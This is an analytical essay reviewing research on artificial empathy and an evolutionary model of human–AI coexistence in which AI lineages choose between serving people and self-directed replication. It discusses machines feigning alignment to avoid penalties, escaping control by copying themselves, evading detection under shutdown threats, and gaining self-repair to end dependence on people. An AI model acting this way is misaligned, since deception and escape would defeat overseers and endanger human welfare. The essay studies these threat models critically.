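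*Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors include Damasio and Man, proposes artificial empathy on this basis. Christov-Moore and colleagues object that existing work teaches machines to recognise feelings and respond correctly without giving them feelings of their own. Human sociopaths can also learn to read other people's emotions, and it doesn't stop them from doing harm. The paper concludes that only vulnerable, fully empathic AI can prevent sociopathic robots and protect human welfare. "Only" is too strong, since a well-designed lift protects its passengers without feeling anything. The argument is more plausible for a machine that faces situations nobody planned for.

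A small experiment supports part of this idea. In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) trained simulated agents that each had to keep their own internal state in balance. In one version, an agent could observe its partner's state. In another, the partner's distress directly disturbed the agent's own state. Across three simple environments, the agents learned to help only in the second version.

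But Yoshida and Man built the connection themselves, and in a simulation they could link one agent's state exactly to another's. A robot has no such access to a person's state, so it would have to estimate distress from a face, a voice or a heart monitor, and it could then restore its own balance by sedating the patient or looking away. Someone also has to decide which variables the connection covers, because a machine disturbed only by signs of pain wouldn't respond to a painless disease.

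In a later paper, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to derive care without building it in directly. Their agent is vulnerable, because the world can damage its sensors, limbs and decision-making, and mortal, because some damage is permanent. To stay alive for long, it tries to keep as many future options open as it can. Other agents can add to those options by cooperating or reduce them by competing, so helping others stay capable can be a good way for the agent to protect itself. It may even come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

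Christov-Moore and colleagues offer an argument and a proposed research framework, not a proof, and they write that care "can" emerge, not that it must. Their reasoning works best for people who are useful to the machine. They envision robots looking after the elderly, among other jobs, but a confused, bedridden patient does little to widen a robot's options and isn't a reliable partner. If the machine cares for people as a means of survival, it has the least reason to look after patients like this, who need the most care.

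Vulnerability may also be bad for the machine. *Artificial consciousness* reports a call for a moratorium until 2050 on research into conscious machines, because they might suffer. Some researchers think a machine could be conscious without suffering, but a conscious machine that relies on distress to prevent harm could not avoid suffering unless the distress is only a number the machine minimizes.

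Designers also have to decide how deep a drive to survive should go. In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) make "core directives" one of the five assessable parts of their proposed architecture for AGI. They hold that these directives shape how a system organises everything it learns, so two systems with identical experience but different directives would end up with different knowledge. If they are right, deleting a line of code wouldn't remove self-preservation from a mature system. That would be an advantage if the system's survival depended on people's welfare, and a serious problem if it didn't. Safety is therefore a poor justification for hard-coding the drive until somebody has shown that survival does depend on people's welfare. Subasioglu and Subasioglu haven't implemented their architecture, so it offers no evidence either way.

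### When it pays a machine to help the people who repair it

AI systems already depend on people for electricity, hardware and repairs. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly for this reason. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, test his idea with a model of natural selection. The model tracks which kinds of machine become more common, and it doesn't require the machines to want anything.

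It models "lineages" of AI, each made up of copies that share the same weights and infrastructure. An aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, while a self-directed copy uses all of its resources to make more copies. Each cycle of training and deployment has a probability p of a failure that hits the whole lineage at once. After a failure, people restore an aligned copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s.

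Suppose people always identify the aligned copies correctly and the machines can't repair themselves. A lineage of purely self-directed copies grows fastest until the first failure, when nobody restores it and it dies out. A lineage of purely aligned copies survives but grows more slowly in normal times. A mixture does best in the long run, because the aligned copies act as insurance. If a is the lineage's ability to repair itself, relative to people's ability to repair it, selection favours this share of aligned behaviour:

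p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

A result below 0 counts as 0, and one above 1 counts as 1. The formula assumes that s is above one half. With a 5% chance of failure and a 10% cost of helping, the formula gives these results.

| How often people restore the right copies (s) | Self-repair relative to human repair (a) | Share of aligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 38% |
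| 74% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.2 | 31% |
| 100% | 0.53 | 0% |

The machines in the third row depend entirely on people, yet selection favours no help at all, which shows that Butler's argument is incomplete. If help makes people better at repairing all machines, lineages that gave none benefit too. Selection favours helping only if people direct their repairs towards the machines that helped. The outlook is better if people also reward helpful systems in normal times, and selection favours full alignment when the extra reward makes up for what those systems lose by helping.

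These percentages are not forecasts, since Lo and Zhao say that the quantities in the model are hard to estimate and that real AI evolution depends on companies' decisions about what to build. The insurance also works only if copies of the same system act independently. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, mixing would bring no advantage.

### How the dependence can disappear

In the last row of the table, alignment vanishes when machines are only about half as good at repairing themselves as people are. Lo and Zhao describe two ways for a lineage to reach that level.

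A lineage can spend resources on serving people, who then repair it, or on its own capacity for self-repair. If people restore the right copies 95% of the time and helping them takes 10% of the lineage's resources, each unit spent on helping yields nine units of extra human repair. Once a unit spent on self-repair yields more than nine units of repair, self-repair becomes the best strategy, and the aligned share drops abruptly to zero.

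The other way is to multiply. If people can provide only a fixed amount of repair, each copy gets less as the number of copies grows. A lineage that starts with a self-repair ratio of 0.05 passes 0.53 when its population has grown about elevenfold, even if its technology doesn't improve. If the machines can also keep growing without human help, the loss of alignment is permanent.

People may also stop checking which systems have been helpful, because checking takes effort and those who never check can still benefit. In the model, when everyone shares the benefits equally, people who check have fewer descendants than those who don't, and eventually nobody checks.

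People could instead restrict machines that they judge to be self-directed. But the judgement is sometimes wrong, and a machine might do better by only looking aligned or by copying itself where nobody can stop it. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, helping people reduces a machine's copies by 10%, looking aligned by 15% and escaping by 20%, and people misjudge one case in ten. Genuinely aligned machines do best only if the penalty for being judged self-directed removes between about 12% and 56% of a machine's copies. A weaker penalty favours self-directed machines, while a stronger one favours machines that only look aligned, because they avoid it entirely and genuinely aligned ones sometimes suffer it by mistake. Crable similarly argues that threatening an individual AI with shutdown may only teach it to avoid detection.

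Even a successful restriction may have no lasting effect. If helping people reduces a machine's rate of copying by 5% per cycle, people stop favouring helpful machines, and a human generation spans 50 cycles, then the number of fully aligned copies falls by about 92% relative to self-directed ones within that generation.

### Enough alignment for people to survive

Selection may also preserve some alignment but too little of it. In the model, aligned activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly. Both effects become stronger as machines become more numerous relative to people. Suppose the human population would grow by 1% per generation without AI. Suppose also that, once machines are extremely numerous, a fully aligned AI population would add 4 percentage points and a fully self-directed one would subtract 4. With an aligned share f,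 growth is then

1 + 4f − 4(1 − f) = 8f − 3

People need an aligned share above 37.5%. In the fourth row of the table, selection favours 31%, so the machines would still help people nearly a third of the time, but the human population would shrink by about half a percent per generation. If the machines can outgrow people without any human repair, Lo and Zhao prove that a share below the required one eventually reduces the human population to zero.

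The outcome can also depend on luck. In some of the simulations, a larger human population repairs machines better, which makes helping people more worthwhile. But growing numbers of machines also do more damage while their alignment is too low. From identical starting conditions, alignment reached the required level within ten human generations in 52% of 1,000 runs. One run that went well for people had five shared failures in the first generation, compared with one failure in a run that went badly. The failures held the machines back while the human population grew.

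Machines' complete dependence on people for repair gives people some protection. If machines can't repair themselves at all, and people's ability to repair them falls to zero as the human population does, that population can't dwindle to nothing. As it declines, each failure destroys more machines, and the machines do less harm. This result also assumes a limit on how strongly machines can affect human growth, but it holds even when the machines do too little for people to thrive. In one simulation, the human population fell, the machines collapsed, people recovered, and the machines began to multiply again.

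Of these proposals, this one comes closest to a machine that can't destroy people without destroying itself, but it guarantees very little welfare. It concerns the size of the human population, not how well people live, and it allows that population to collapse repeatedly. It also requires that machines never learn to repair themselves, although in the same model a lineage that gains this ability with no offsetting disadvantage grows faster than one without it.
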